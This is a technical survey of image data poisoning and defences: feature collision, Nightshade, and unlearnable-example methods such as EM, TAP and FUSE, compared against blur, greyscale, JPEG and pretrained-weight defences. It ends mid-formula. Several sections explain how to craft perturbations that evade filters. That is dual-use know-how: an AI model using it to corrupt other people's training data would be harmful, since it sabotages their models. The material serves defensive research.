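# Filtering and detecting poisoned images before training, and how the result depends on the feature extractor

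## How image poisoning works and what a filter has to achieve

Image poisoning means altering images slightly so that a machine-learning model trained on them learns the wrong thing. The changes are usually too faint for a person to notice, and the altered images enter the training set alongside ordinary ones. Some poisoners want a classifier to fail on an image they choose. Others are artists who want to stop image generators from using their work. The technique is much the same in both cases, so we use neutral terms for the two parties. The *poisoner* alters the images, and the *trainer* collects them and trains a model on them.

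Attackers can get poisoned images into training sets because trainers collect images with little checking. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) puts the training sets of image generators such as Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 at between 500 million and 5 billion images, scraped from the web. Nobody looks through a collection of that size. The collectors typically run an automated check for captions that match their images poorly, and do little else. Trainers also build new versions by continuing to train earlier ones, as they did for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1, so an image posted after one release can still be used to train the next.

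Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, described a poisoner who targets image classifiers by putting perturbed images online and waiting for a bot to scrape them. The attack can work even if human labellers label every image correctly, because the poison is in the pixels rather than the labels. Researchers call this *clean-label* poisoning. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, add that a poisoner with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets that trainers use.

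### How a small change moves a picture's features

An image model usually has a *feature extractor*, written F, that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called the picture's *features*, and another part that works with those numbers. In a classifier, the extractor is typically every layer except the last. In a *latent diffusion model*, the design behind Stable Diffusion, an image encoder first compresses each picture and the model learns to generate in the compressed space, so the encoder serves as F. The rest of the model treats two pictures with nearly the same features in nearly the same way, however different they look to a person.

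Take a picture x of a hook and a photograph t of a fish, a pair that Zhu and colleagues use. The poisoner wants the trained model to call this particular fish a hook. To get there, the poisoner searches for a *perturbation* δ, a small change to the pixels of x, that makes the following sum as small as possible:

‖δ‖² + μ‖F(x+δ) − F(t)‖²

The term ‖δ‖² keeps the altered picture close to the original, so a person still sees a hook. The term ‖F(x+δ) − F(t)‖² measures how far the features of the altered hook lie from those of the fish. The number μ sets how much visible change the poisoner will accept to get a closer match.

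*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this method, known as feature collision. According to the paper, the trainer's classifier has to learn that the altered picture, which is labeled a hook, is a hook, even though its features lie among those of fish. The boundary between the two classes therefore rotates to put the altered picture on the hook side, and the fish photograph whose features are close by ends up there too. Because that photograph was never in the training set, training doesn't correct the error.

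Feature matching predates its use in poisoning. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes work by Sabour and colleagues, who altered a picture until the output of a chosen hidden layer resembled the output for a different picture. When they converted the altered picture's output back into an image, it looked like the other picture. Nightshade, a tool for artists, uses the same idea to poison image generators, for instance by altering a picture captioned as a dog so that its features resemble those of a cat.

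Small changes to the pixel values can be enough because their effects add up, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains. The simplest possible extractor multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, written w·x. Adding δ to the picture changes the total to w·x + w·δ. Suppose the picture has n pixel values, the weights have an average size of m, and no value may change by more than ε. A poisoner who raises the pixels with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights can then shift the total by εmn. This shift can be large even when ε is tiny, because a colour picture 512 pixels square has 786,432 values. Random noise of the same strength shifts the total far less, because its changes match the signs of the weights only by chance and their effects mostly cancel.

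A poisoned picture does not always look the same as the original. It has to match hundreds or thousands of features at once, and Zhu and colleagues found that the search for a match often added parts of the fish to the picture of the hook. One of their altered hooks had a visible tail, and another had almost a whole fish in it.

### Poisoning and adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is a picture altered to fool a model that has already been trained. Vassilev and colleagues place poisoning in the training stage and adversarial examples in the deployment stage. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) makes the same distinction by what the attacker changes: an adversarial example alters the test picture but not the model, while poisoning alters the training data but not the test picture.

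*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) describes adversarial examples and poisoning in one notation. For an adversarial example, the attacker looks for the change δ to a picture x that maximises the error ℓ(y, x+δ, w), where y is the correct label and the weights w stay fixed. For poison meant to do general damage, the attacker maximises the error L(D, w\*) on a set D of clean pictures, where w\* is the weights that training produces with the poison in the training set. Every change to the poison changes w\*, so each step of the search requires a full training run. In feature collision, the poisoner avoids these runs by working against a fixed extractor and assumes that the poison will have the intended effect after training.

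The trainer's model does not exist yet when the poisoner alters the images, so the poisoner cannot query it or inspect its weights. The poisoner has to compute the perturbation δ on a substitute, the *surrogate extractor*. *Transfer* is the degree to which δ also works on the *target extractor*, the one the trainer uses. The trainer can act between collecting the images and training on them, an opportunity that the owner of a finished model under attack does not have. A *preprocessing defence* is any change to the images, or selection among them, in that interval. An *adaptive poisoner* knows which defence the trainer will use and computes δ to survive it.

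How well a defense works against adversarial examples is a poor guide to how well it will work against poisoned images. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* argued in 2018 that training the model on adversarial examples, a common defense against them, had no counterpart for poisoned data.

Poisoners also have different goals. Targeted poisoning, as in the hook and fish example, spoils one chosen prediction but leaves overall accuracy intact, so the trainer can't detect it from the usual accuracy figures. *Unlearnable examples* are training images perturbed so that a classifier trained on them does badly on clean images in general. A *cloak* is a perturbation that an image's owner applies to protect an artistic style or a face.

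### Two claims from a comment thread

In January 2024 the University of Chicago team behind Nightshade released it as a program for Windows and Mac. When the technology site Hackaday reported the release, commenters argued about countermeasures, and their argument included the two claims that matter most to someone training a model.

One commenter thought a simple countermeasure might work: "Applying a blur or random gradient might be enough". The commenter did not define "random gradient", but it probably means a random ramp from light to dark laid over the picture. If that failed, the commenter suggested, trainers could build a model that recognises treated images and leaves them out. A model or score that labels an image as poisoned or clean is called a *detector*.

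The commenter who replied to both suggestions argued that training an AI to remove the poison is hard because the poison mostly looks like normal variation. Filtering is also a problem because the poison works on the feature extractor, so a picture filtered heavily enough to remove the poison "would fail your feature extractor, too". The commenter conceded that the poison's "effectiveness drops on different feature extractors".

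Other commenters also disagreed. One said the poison remains after blurring, compression, random gradients and even photographing the screen. Another expected that a script shrinking every image to 90% of its size would easily defeat it. Nobody in the thread reported their own measurements. The commenters also mixed up two questions, whether a filter removes the poison and what drawbacks the filter has if it does. A small calculation separates the two.

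### Four pixels and a blur

A four-pixel picture with values (100, 100, 60, 60) is light on the left and darker on the right. If a blur replaces each pixel with the average of itself and the next one, pairing the last pixel with the first, the result is (100, 80, 60, 80).

Extractor A has the weights (1, −1, 1, −1), so it responds to fine stripes. Extractor B has the weights (1, 1, −1, −1), so it responds to differences between the left and right halves. On the original picture, A gives 100 − 100 + 60 − 60 = 0, and B gives 100 + 100 − 60 − 60 = 80.

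The perturbation (2, −2, 2, −2) changes no pixel by more than 2. It adds 8 to the output of A and 0 to the output of B. The blur removes it, because averaging each 2 with a −2 gives zero.

The perturbation (2, 2, −2, −2) is just as faint, and adds 0 to A and 8 to B. The blur turns it into (2, 0, −2, 0), which adds 4 to B. But the blur also halves B's response to the picture itself, from 80 to 40, so the poison's contribution stays at 10% of the picture's.

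Another extractor, C, has the weights (1, 0, 0, −1), which are half of A's weights plus half of B's. It responds both to stripes and to the difference between left and right. The table shows every output before and after the blur.

| Extractor | Picture (100, 100, 60, 60) | Perturbation (2, −2, 2, −2) | Perturbation (2, 2, −2, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 → 0 | 8 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| B (1, 1, −1, −1) | 80 → 40 | 0 → 0 | 8 → 4 |
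| C (1, 0, 0, −1) | 40 → 20 | 4 → 0 | 4 → 2 |

The commenters' reply is right for extractor A. The blur removes the poison, but it also removes everything A measures, so A then outputs 0 for every picture. For example, A outputs 80 for the striped picture (100, 60, 100, 60) before the blur. The blur flattens the picture to (80, 80, 80, 80), and A's output drops to 0.

It is also right on extractor B, where the blur fails to remove the poison. The perturbation (2, 2, −2, −2) is exactly one tenth of the picture's deviation from its average brightness of 80. A linear filter (one that only takes weighted sums of pixels) that keeps a uniform grey uniform must therefore shrink B's response to both by the same factor, so it cannot remove the poison without also removing the picture.

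The reply is wrong for extractor C and the poison (2, −2, 2, −2). The blur reduces the extractor's response to the poison from 4 to 0, and its response to the picture from 40 to 20. If the lower contrast is a problem, the trainer can double the contrast to bring the response back to 40. So the reply holds when the poison has the same pattern as the content the extractor needs, but not when the extractor responds to both and their patterns differ, because a filter can then remove the poison without removing the content.

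The trainer wins on C only if the poisoner has not anticipated the blur. An adaptive poisoner would switch to (2, 2, −2, −2), which adds the same 4 to C and keeps its 10% share after blurring. The argument about filters also does not apply to a detector, which discards some pictures and leaves the rest unaltered. The four-pixel example cannot test the reply's separate claim that poison looks too much like normal variation for a detector to find.

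Real extractors produce long lists of numbers and are not linear, although Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for sums like these to explain their weakness. Real filters can also be nonlinear. *Purification*, for instance, rebuilds an image with a generative or upscaling model to remove the perturbation, and that model can add detail that no weighted average of pixels would. Experiments are needed to show which row of the table a real case resembles.

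### Two ways in which the extractor matters

Poison made for one extractor may have no effect on another. Zhu and colleagues note that in feature collision, images whose features are close under one extractor may not be close under a different one. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) makes the stronger claim that if the trainer updates the extractor, the collision disappears and the attack fails.

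Demontis and colleagues estimated how much of the damage should transfer from the surrogate to the target. The damage to the target approximately equals what a poisoner with full knowledge could have done, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. Each gradient gives the direction in which a change to the picture raises that model's error fastest. For the toy extractors, the weights give this direction. A and B are at right angles, so the cosine is 0 and nothing transfers. A and C are 45 degrees apart, so the cosine is about 0.71. The perturbation (2, −2, 2, −2) adds 4 to C, which is about 71% of the 5.7 that the best perturbation of the same length would add, as the formula predicts. The formula relies on a linear approximation, but experiments on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces confirmed its main prediction that poison transfers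 better when the surrogate's gradient is more closely aligned with the target's.

A poisoner can also plan for an unknown extractor, so changing the extractor does not always stop the attack. Zhu and colleagues computed their poison on several surrogate models. They placed a handful of altered hooks around the fish in feature space, so that its features were close to a weighted average of theirs. If the fish is exactly such an average, any linear classifier that labels all the surrounding pictures as hooks must also label the fish a hook. This leaves far more room for error than making each hook's features match the fish's. They reported success rates above 50% on models they had no access to, with poison in only 1% of the training set, but they assumed that the poisoner could collect training data similar to the trainer's.

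Many trainers freeze an existing extractor and train only a small classifier on top, which also helps the poisoner because the extractor's features stay fixed. Poisoning is harder when everything is trained together, because the extractor changes as it learns. Zhu and colleagues note that in this setting the earlier feature-collision attack needed up to 30% of the target picture superimposed on about 40 poison images, and still succeeded only about 60% of the time.

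The defence depends on the extractor too. The blur fully protects C against (2, −2, 2, −2) but does not protect B at all against (2, 2, −2, −2). A detector that scores pictures by how much they change A's output would flag (2, −2, 2, −2) but miss (2, 2, −2, −2), which harms B but does not change A's output.

Experimenters can also mistake one kind of dependence for the other. Suppose someone poisons pictures with (2, −2, 2, −2), blurs them, trains on B, and finds no ill effect. This result doesn't show that the blur worked, because the unblurred poison had no effect on B either. To test a filter fairly, they first have to show that the unfiltered poison works on the extractor they are using.

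### Three tests for a defence

The first test of a filter is whether it removes the poison's effect. This has to be checked in the behaviour of a model trained on the filtered images, because the size of the leftover perturbation can mislead. On B, the blur halved the perturbation without reducing the poison's effect. For a detector, the relevant figure is *recall*, the share of poisoned images that it flags. Even when recall is high, the poisoned images it misses may be enough for the attack to work.

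The second question is whether a clean image is still useful after filtering. A trainer can check by filtering pictures that were never poisoned, training a model on them, and comparing it with one trained on the originals. The blur fails this test completely on A and passes it tolerably on C. One Hackaday commenter pointed out that lowering the quality of an image generator's training images lowers the quality of its outputs.

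The third is whether the filter loses few clean images, and it applies mainly to detectors. The *false positive rate* is the share of clean images that the detector flags; *precision* is the share of flagged images that are poisoned. Precision depends heavily on how common poison is. On a laboratory set of 1,000 poisoned and 1,000 clean images, a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate flags 900 and 100 respectively, so its precision is 90%. On a million scraped images, of which 1,000 are poisoned, the same detector catches 900 poisoned images but also discards 99,900 clean ones, and its precision falls to about 0.9%. The loss may be more harmful if the discarded clean images are mostly unusual ones, since, as Shan and colleagues point out, clean outliers help a generator a lot with borderline cases.

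## Blurring, greyscale and JPEG compression against unlearnable images

Unlearnable examples are the easiest kind of poison to test a filter on, because the trained classifier's accuracy on clean test images is enough to measure the damage. The poisoner is typically someone who publishes photographs and doesn't want other people to train on them. Most experiments use CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, so random guessing gives 10% accuracy.

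### How a false cue displaces the picture

A classifier trained on unlearnable images usually starts from random weights, so the poisoned images shape its feature extractor, whereas the hook-and-fish attack targeted an extractor that already existed. The poisoner gives the images of each class a faint pattern that is easier to learn than anything the photographs show. The classifier learns the pattern and its training error drops to almost zero, but it learns little that helps it classify clean images, which lack the pattern.

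Error-minimising noise, or EM, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2021, searches for such patterns directly. Write f_θ for a classifier with weights θ, and ℓ for its error on an image x with the correct label y. The poisoner looks for

min over δ, min over θ: average of ℓ(f_θ(x+δ), y), with no pixel value changed by more than 8/255

Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so 8/255 is eight levels on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The poisoner trains a surrogate for a few steps on the perturbed images, adjusts the perturbations to lower the surrogate's error further, and repeats. When an image's error is already near zero, training has almost nothing to correct, so the classifier stops learning from the photograph.

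Targeted adversarial poisoning, or TAP (Fowl and colleagues, 2021), uses a surrogate that the poisoner has already trained, with fixed weights θ\*. The poisoner picks a wrong class t(y) for each correct class y and looks for

min over δ: average of ℓ(f_θ\*(x+δ), t(y)), with the same limit on δ

The results are adversarial examples used as training data. A picture of a dog might acquire features that the surrogate associates with cats while keeping its correct label, "dog". A classifier trained on many such pictures learns to associate cat features with the label "dog", and then misclassifies clean images of cats as dogs. The search has to be thorough. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) recount in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* that adversarial examples from a 20-step search fail as training poison, while those from a 250-step search succeed.

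A rough calculation shows how a faint pattern can affect a linear classifier more than the photograph it is added to. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Suppose every image of one class carries the same random pattern of +8 and −8, and the classifier adds the pixel values where the pattern is positive and subtracts them where it is negative. The pattern then contributes 3,072 × 8 = 24,576 to the total. If the photograph's own values typically lie 60 levels from their average, most of them cancel because the signs are random, and they typically contribute about 60 × √3,072, or 3,300, so the pattern's contribution is about seven times as large.

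Liu and colleagues tested whether trained classifiers follow the cue. They added perturbations from randomly chosen training images to clean test images and counted how often the predicted class matched the perturbation's class. With autoregressive perturbations (AR), which the poisoner computes without a surrogate, the two matched 99.52% of the time, so the classifier almost entirely ignored the images themselves. For a variant of EM built to withstand adversarial training, the rate was 17.97%, so reliance on the cue doesn't explain every method.

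### A comparison from 2024

Meng, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples*, filtered CIFAR-10 training images in several ways, trained ResNet-18 (a small standard classifier) on them, and tested it on clean images. Their June 2024 table is still useful for comparing the filters, though poisoners have since produced stronger perturbations. All figures are test accuracy in per cent.

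| Filter applied before training | Clean data | EM | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.59 | 10.10 | 25.90 |
| Gaussian blur, 3×3 | 94.54 | 10.01 | 26.09 |
| Mean filter, 3×3 | 49.70 | 10.63 | 31.68 |
| Median filter, 3×3 | 86.64 | 24.27 | 65.12 |
| Two bits per colour channel | 89.07 | 35.90 | 80.25 |
| Greyscale | 92.80 | 69.29 | 26.36 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 90.89 | 87.82 | 90.31 |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 85.22 | 84.80 | 84.77 |

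The clean column shows how much each filter reduces accuracy on clean images, and it also gives the highest accuracy a trainer can hope to recover from poisoned ones. JPEG compression at quality 50 brings accuracy on TAP within one percentage point of that limit, and on EM within about three.

Both blurs failed, for opposite reasons. Each replaces a pixel with a weighted average of the three-by-three square around it. The mean filter weights all nine pixels equally. The Gaussian filter gives more distant pixels less weight, and Meng and colleagues set its standard deviation to 0.1. If that is in pixels, as is usual, a direct neighbour gets e⁻⁵⁰ (about 2 × 10⁻²²) times the weight of the centre, so an image stored in 256 levels comes out unchanged. The Gaussian row is then effectively a second run without a filter, and can't count as evidence that poison survives blurring.

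The Gaussian filter changes nothing, so accuracy should be about the same with it as without a filter. On CIFAR-10 the two runs agree to within a fifth of a percentage point. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, accuracy on EM data is 2.84% without a filter and 73.47% with the Gaussian one. Something else must have differed between the two runs, so there is little reason to trust the EM figures for CIFAR-100.

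The mean filter is a true blur, but at this size it cut clean accuracy by almost half and left accuracy on EM-poisoned data unchanged. Part of the loss may come from training on blurred images and testing on sharp ones. The table doesn't include a moderate blur, which a trainer would reasonably try first.

In *FUSE*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a low-pass filter, which blurs an image by splitting it into waves and deleting those above a chosen frequency. With the cutoff halfway up their scale, clean accuracy fell only from 94.66% to 90.41%. Accuracy on EM data rose only from 16.42% to 23.56%. It rose much further on LSP, random patterns that a linear classifier can tell apart (from 13.54% to 54.16%), and on TUE, perturbations meant to transfer across datasets and training methods (from 10.03% to 52.16%). So a blur can remove a good part of some poisons without doing much damage to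 the image.

### Why each filter works on some perturbations only

Whether a blur removes a pattern depends on the pattern's *spatial frequency*, or how quickly it varies across the image. In one direction, a three-pixel average multiplies the strength of a wave that repeats every p pixels by (1 + 2cos(2π/p))/3. This removes a wave that repeats every three pixels, but keeps a third of the strength of one that repeats every four, 80% for every eight and 95% for every sixteen. A cue made of broad patches can therefore pass almost unchanged through a filter that removes the photograph's texture. EM seems to be an example of this under the mean filter.

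On average, blurring removes proportionally more of an unlearnable perturbation than of the photograph it was added to. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, found that photographs have most of their energy in low frequencies, while unlearnable perturbations have relatively more in middle and high frequencies. But high frequencies also carry information about the class, so blurring always discards something the classifier could have used. When Cai and colleagues deleted the lower half of the frequencies from clean images, a classifier trained on what remained still reached 92.30% accuracy.

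Greyscale conversion removes colour regardless of spatial frequency. It replaces the red, green and blue values of a pixel with one weighted sum, typically 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. A perturbation that adds 8 to red and subtracts 4 from green changes this sum by only 0.04, so the conversion removes almost all of it. A perturbation that adds 8 to all three colours raises the sum by 8 and is fully preserved. The rise from 10.10% to 69.29% on EM data suggests that much of EM's cue lies in colour differences. The result for TAP hardly changes, so its cue must lie mostly in brightness.

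JPEG compression acts on both, and it does so by rounding:

1. The encoder converts the three colours into one brightness channel and two colour-difference channels, and usually halves the resolution of the colour channels.
2. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels.
3. It rewrites each block as a sum of 64 fixed wave patterns, from uniform to a fine checkerboard. The block's 64 pixel values become 64 coefficients, one per wave.
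4. It divides each coefficient by a step size from a table and rounds the result to a whole number. This is *quantisation*, and it is where most of the loss happens.
5. The decoder multiplies the whole numbers by the step sizes and adds the waves up again.

At quality 50, the standard brightness table has steps between 10 and 121, with the smaller ones mostly at low frequencies. The random pattern of +8 and −8 contributes about 8 to each of the 64 coefficients. For 53 of them the step is larger than 16, so 8 is less than half a step and rounds to zero wherever the photograph itself contributes nothing. A uniform brightening by 8 instead adds 64 to the lowest-frequency coefficient and nothing to the others. The step there is 16, so the brightening survives as exactly four steps.

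Rounding removes less of the cue where the photograph has a large coefficient of its own. If the cue adds 8 to a coefficient with a step of 40, the rounded value changes in about one picture in five, and then by the full 40. The cue survives on average, but most pictures no longer carry it. Rounding removes more of the cue from colour differences than from brightness, because the colour table has larger steps. Since JPEG rounds both, this fits the 2024 results, where JPEG worked on EM, which greyscale had also weakened, and on TAP, which greyscale had not.

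Of the other two filters in the table, one also rounds values and the other discards extremes. Reducing each channel to two bits leaves four levels of each colour, so a shift of 8 usually disappears unless the pixel's value is near a boundary between levels. The median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which removes isolated specks. It therefore works well against one-pixel shortcuts (OPS), an attack that changes a single pixel in each image. Meng and colleagues got 86.86% on OPS data with the median filter and 17.31% with the mean filter, which only spreads the speck out.

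*Image Shortcut Squeezing* (Liu, Zhao and Larson, 2023), the paper that made greyscale and JPEG the standard filters against unlearnable examples, attributes a perturbation's frequency to how the surrogate was trained. A barely trained surrogate, as in EM, yields slowly varying perturbations, while a fully trained one, as in TAP, yields fine-grained ones. Networks tend to learn coarse patterns before fine ones, which would explain the difference. The results in the 2024 table are consistent with this, since the median filter, which removes fine detail, brings TAP to 65.12% but EM only to 24.27%. A trainer who knew how the poisoner had trained the surrogate could pick the filter accordingly. In practice the trainer doesn't know, so JPEG is the safer choice because it affects both kinds of perturbation.

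The individual accuracy figures are less reliable than their two decimal places suggest. With EM data and JPEG at quality 50, Meng and colleagues report 87.82%, while Liu and colleagues report 55.12% for the same dataset and architecture. For greyscale, Liu and colleagues report the higher figure, 89.15% against 69.29%. Each team generated its own EM perturbations and trained its own classifiers. At quality 10 their results are closer, and both teams find that accuracy on EM data is near the accuracy on clean data. Meng and colleagues report 84.80% on EM data and 85.22% on clean data, and Liu and colleagues report 80.94% and 83.90%.

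Results also differ on larger images. On a hundred classes of ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs, Meng and colleagues found that greyscale lowered accuracy on EM data from 28.99% to 17.93%. JPEG compression at quality 50 raised accuracy on TAP data to only 37.98%, compared with 69.36% for clean data. At quality 10, TAP accuracy reached 53.40%, out of a possible 56.83%, so the trainer could still remove the poison, but only by degrading the images more.

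Adversarial training changes the training procedure, not the stored images. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, it reached 84.28% accuracy on EM data and 83.57% on TAP data, compared with 84.19% on clean data. So the 2018 argument that adversarial training has no counterpart for poisoned data doesn't hold for unlearnable examples. JPEG compression at quality 10 achieved about the same accuracy with far less computation.

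### Perturbations built to survive filters

Some poisoning methods are designed to survive these filters. Meng and colleagues use a neural network to hide a second picture in each image, such as a desk in a photograph of a snake, so that a person cannot see it. The hidden pictures within a class all have the same outline. This is meant to make the hidden shape hard to filter out without also removing the photograph's own shapes. Models trained on the filtered images reached only 10.32% accuracy with greyscale, 10.20% with the mean filter and 15.58% with the median filter, but JPEG compression at quality 50 brought accuracy back to 78.96%.

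FUSE spreads the perturbation over all frequencies, so that no cutoff can separate it from the picture. A generator network produces the perturbations. At every training step the method deletes a random band of frequencies from the perturbed image, and the generator has to make the remaining bands sufficient to mislead the surrogate. A second term rewards the generator for a high spectral entropy

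H(δ) = −Σ P(u,v) log P(u,v)

where P(u,v) is the share of the perturbation's energy at frequency (u,v). The entropy is highest when the energy is spread evenly. A third part of the method uses the surrogate's predictions on the fast half of the image as targets for the slow half, so that the slow half misleads in the same way.

The low-pass filter that raised accuracy to 54.16% on LSP left it at 10.13% on FUSE. When Cai and colleagues left out the random deletion, FUSE accuracy rose to 57.35% with the filter but stayed at 11.13% without filtering. This is good evidence for their account that, without the random deletion, the generator puts the cue into high frequencies, which a blur removes.

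JPEG compression is harder for FUSE to withstand. Cai and colleagues combined it with the low-pass filter and got 25.41% accuracy at quality 50, 35.16% at quality 20 and 54.56% at quality 10. They describe accuracy as near random guessing across a wide range of qualities, which is fair for light compression but overstates the protection under heavier compression. Clean data gave 82.24% at quality 10, so the poison still lowered accuracy by about 28 points there. On the ImageNet classes, FUSE held accuracy below 10% at every quality.

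They also tested three defences that learn something about the perturbation before removing it. D-VAE is a purification method that passes each image through a network with a deliberately narrow channel and learns to separate the perturbation from the picture while rebuilding the image. AN-SDA combines detection with purification. Orthogonal projection trains a linear classifier on the raw pixels, assuming it will rely on the cue, and then subtracts the part of every image that lies along the classifier's weights.

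| Defence | Clean data | EM | LSP | AR | OPS | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-VAE | 93.29 | 91.42 | 91.20 | 91.77 | 88.95 | 12.23 |
| AN-SDA | 92.76 | 88.01 | 64.34 | 80.20 | 78.83 | 25.07 |
| Orthogonal projection | 90.16 | 65.17 | 87.99 | 13.03 | 87.94 | 10.50 |

D-VAE beats every older method by a wide margin and does little harm on clean images. Orthogonal projection works where its assumption holds, as with LSP, and fails on AR. FUSE defeats all three defences. Two things weaken the comparison. First, the older methods' figures for orthogonal projection match those in the 2024 paper by Meng and colleagues to the second decimal, so they probably come from an earlier set of runs. Second, all three defences are older than FUSE. Cai and colleagues knew about the filters when they designed the attack, and nobody had yet adapted a defence to it.

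Liu and colleagues went the opposite way and made the surrogate as simple as possible. Their method, perturbation-induced linearization or PIL, uses a linear classifier f, trained on the clean images, and looks for the δ that minimises

λ · CE(f(δ), y) + (1−λ) · KL(f(x−δ), uniform)

The cross-entropy, CE, is small when the classifier can tell the label from the perturbation alone. KL, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, is small when the altered picture looks equally like all the classes. The weight λ is 0.9. The poisoner then publishes x−δ, and a network trained on it learns to associate −δ with the label. Perturbing CIFAR-10 takes 41 seconds, compared with 1,650 for EM and about 40,000 for TAP.

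PIL withstands greyscale conversion: a model trained on the converted images reaches 17.01% accuracy, compared with 89.15% for EM in the same set of runs. PIL is only slightly more resistant to JPEG compression than EM. At quality 50, accuracy is 50.87% for PIL and 55.12% for EM, while LSP (which Liu and colleagues call SP) resists compression better than both, at 34.72%. At quality 10, accuracy on PIL data rises to 76.71%, out of a possible 83.90%.

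Liu and colleagues claim that unlearnable examples in general push a deep network towards behaving like a linear one. They tested this with a one-step adversarial attack that works best on nearly linear models. When half of the training images carried PIL perturbations, an attack limited to 2/255 lowered the classifier's accuracy by 67.6 points, compared with 49.5 for a classifier trained on the clean half alone. All eight kinds of unlearnable examples they tried showed the same tendency. However, vulnerability to one attack is an indirect measure of linearity, because a network can be fragile for other reasons.

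### When only some of the images are poisoned

All the figures so far are for training sets in which the poisoner perturbed every image. That fits a photographer whose whole collection is scraped, but it is a poor model of the web. Liu and colleagues trained on only a clean 40% of CIFAR-10 and got 88.56% accuracy. Adding the other 60% in poisoned form hardly changed that result.

They explain this with one step of gradient descent. Let α be the poisoned share of the training set, η the learning rate, and L_c and L_u the average errors on clean and on poisoned images. The step changes the error on clean images by

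−η ∇L_c · [α∇L_u + (1−α)∇L_c]

In the measurements, the two gradients were nearly orthogonal, so the first product is close to zero and −η(1−α)‖∇L_c‖² remains. The poisoned images therefore slow learning but don't reverse it. They add little to training, and the model suffers only when too few clean images remain.

Cai and colleagues trained on mixtures of clean and poisoned images, with and without their low-pass filter. With half of the images poisoned by EM, accuracy was 92.87% without the filter and 85.72% with it. With 90% poisoned, it was 85.21% without and 83.28% with. The filter helped only when all the images were poisoned, and then it raised accuracy only to 23.56%. LSP data show the same pattern, except that the gain at 100% is large. The filter made the poisoned images useful again, but it also blurred the clean ones, which lowered accuracy by more than the recovered images raised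 it. A trainer who scrapes widely and expects a small share of unlearnable images would do better not to filter.

### Starting from pretrained weights

The trainer can also change the extractor, and sometimes a different architecture is enough to restore much of the accuracy without a filter. In the experiments by Meng and colleagues, TAP held ResNet-18 to 25.93% accuracy, but DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, reached 78.59% and a vision transformer reached 70.96%, both without a filter. EM kept all five architectures below 13%. Testing a filter against TAP on DenseNet-121 would therefore reveal very little about the filter.

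Few people train models from random weights. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) took a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet and continued its training on poisoned CIFAR-10. The table compares its results with those of Cai and colleagues, who belong to the same research group. The two papers' from-scratch figures for these perturbations are the same or nearly the same.

| Training data | From scratch | From scratch, low-pass filter | From ImageNet weights, no filter |
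|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.66 | 90.41 | 84.10 |
| EM | 16.42 | 23.56 | 61.82 |
| TUE | 10.03 | 52.16 | 82.72 |
| LSP | 13.54 | 54.16 | 54.20 |
| GUE | 13.25 | 41.97 | 23.17 |

GUE, another variant, treats the poisoner and the trainer as players in a game. Its low accuracy in the last column is specific to ResNet-18; with the larger ResNet-50, accuracy was 71.42%. TUE loses nearly all its effect.

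Li and colleagues attribute this to pretraining. A pretrained extractor already has useful features for animals and vehicles, so the photograph is no longer harder to learn than the cue. To check, they replaced the pretrained layers with random ones a few at a time, and accuracy on poisoned data fell as they replaced more layers. However, with a low learning rate, the pretrained model reached only 84.10% clean accuracy in their set-up, about ten points less than training from scratch.

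Wang and colleagues located the effect in the early layers. They froze different pairs of ResNet-18's four stages at their pretrained values and trained the rest. On EM data, accuracy was 64.93% with the first two stages frozen and 43.15% with the last two frozen. On AR data, the corresponding figures were 79.27% and 12.41%. Freezing the first two stages lowered accuracy on clean data by only about three points.

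They then measured how much of the perturbation gets through the early layers Φ, using the ratio ‖Φ(x+δ)−Φ(x)‖ / ‖Φ(x)‖. In a network trained from scratch on poisoned images, the ratio grew from layer to layer. In the pretrained network, it started small and stayed small, and the features of clean and poisoned images had a cosine similarity above 0.98 in the first two stages. Their explanation is that pretrained early layers respond mainly to the low-frequency patterns that dominate photographs, so a higher-frequency perturbation is nearly orthogonal to the patterns they respond to, as the stripes were for extractor B in the four-pixel example.

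If that is right, frozen early layers have the same effect as a blur without degrading the images. But frequency can't be the full explanation. EM still works after low-pass filtering on all five architectures that Cai and colleagues tried, with accuracies between 21% and 30%, so much of its cue must be in low frequencies. Yet pretrained weights raised accuracy under EM to between 58% and 81% on the four architectures that Li and colleagues tried, so starting with useful features probably helps too.

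A frozen extractor helped the poisoner in feature collision by providing a fixed target. With unlearnable images, its effect depends on whether the poisoner knows the trainer's starting weights. When Wang and colleagues computed perturbations on the same ImageNet weights that the trainer would use, accuracy fell as low as 28% even with the early layers frozen. When the trainer started from other weights, including other versions trained on ImageNet, accuracy was 45% or higher.

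Li and colleagues also found that giving older methods a pretrained surrogate isn't enough. EM then allowed 59.84%, hardly less than before. Their own method, BAIT, makes the perturbation fight the photograph openly. Let x_i be a picture of class i and δ_j the perturbation that belongs to class j. The poisoner looks for

min over δ: average of ℓ(f_θ(x_i+δ_j), j), where θ minimises the average of ℓ(f_θ(x_i+δ_i), i)

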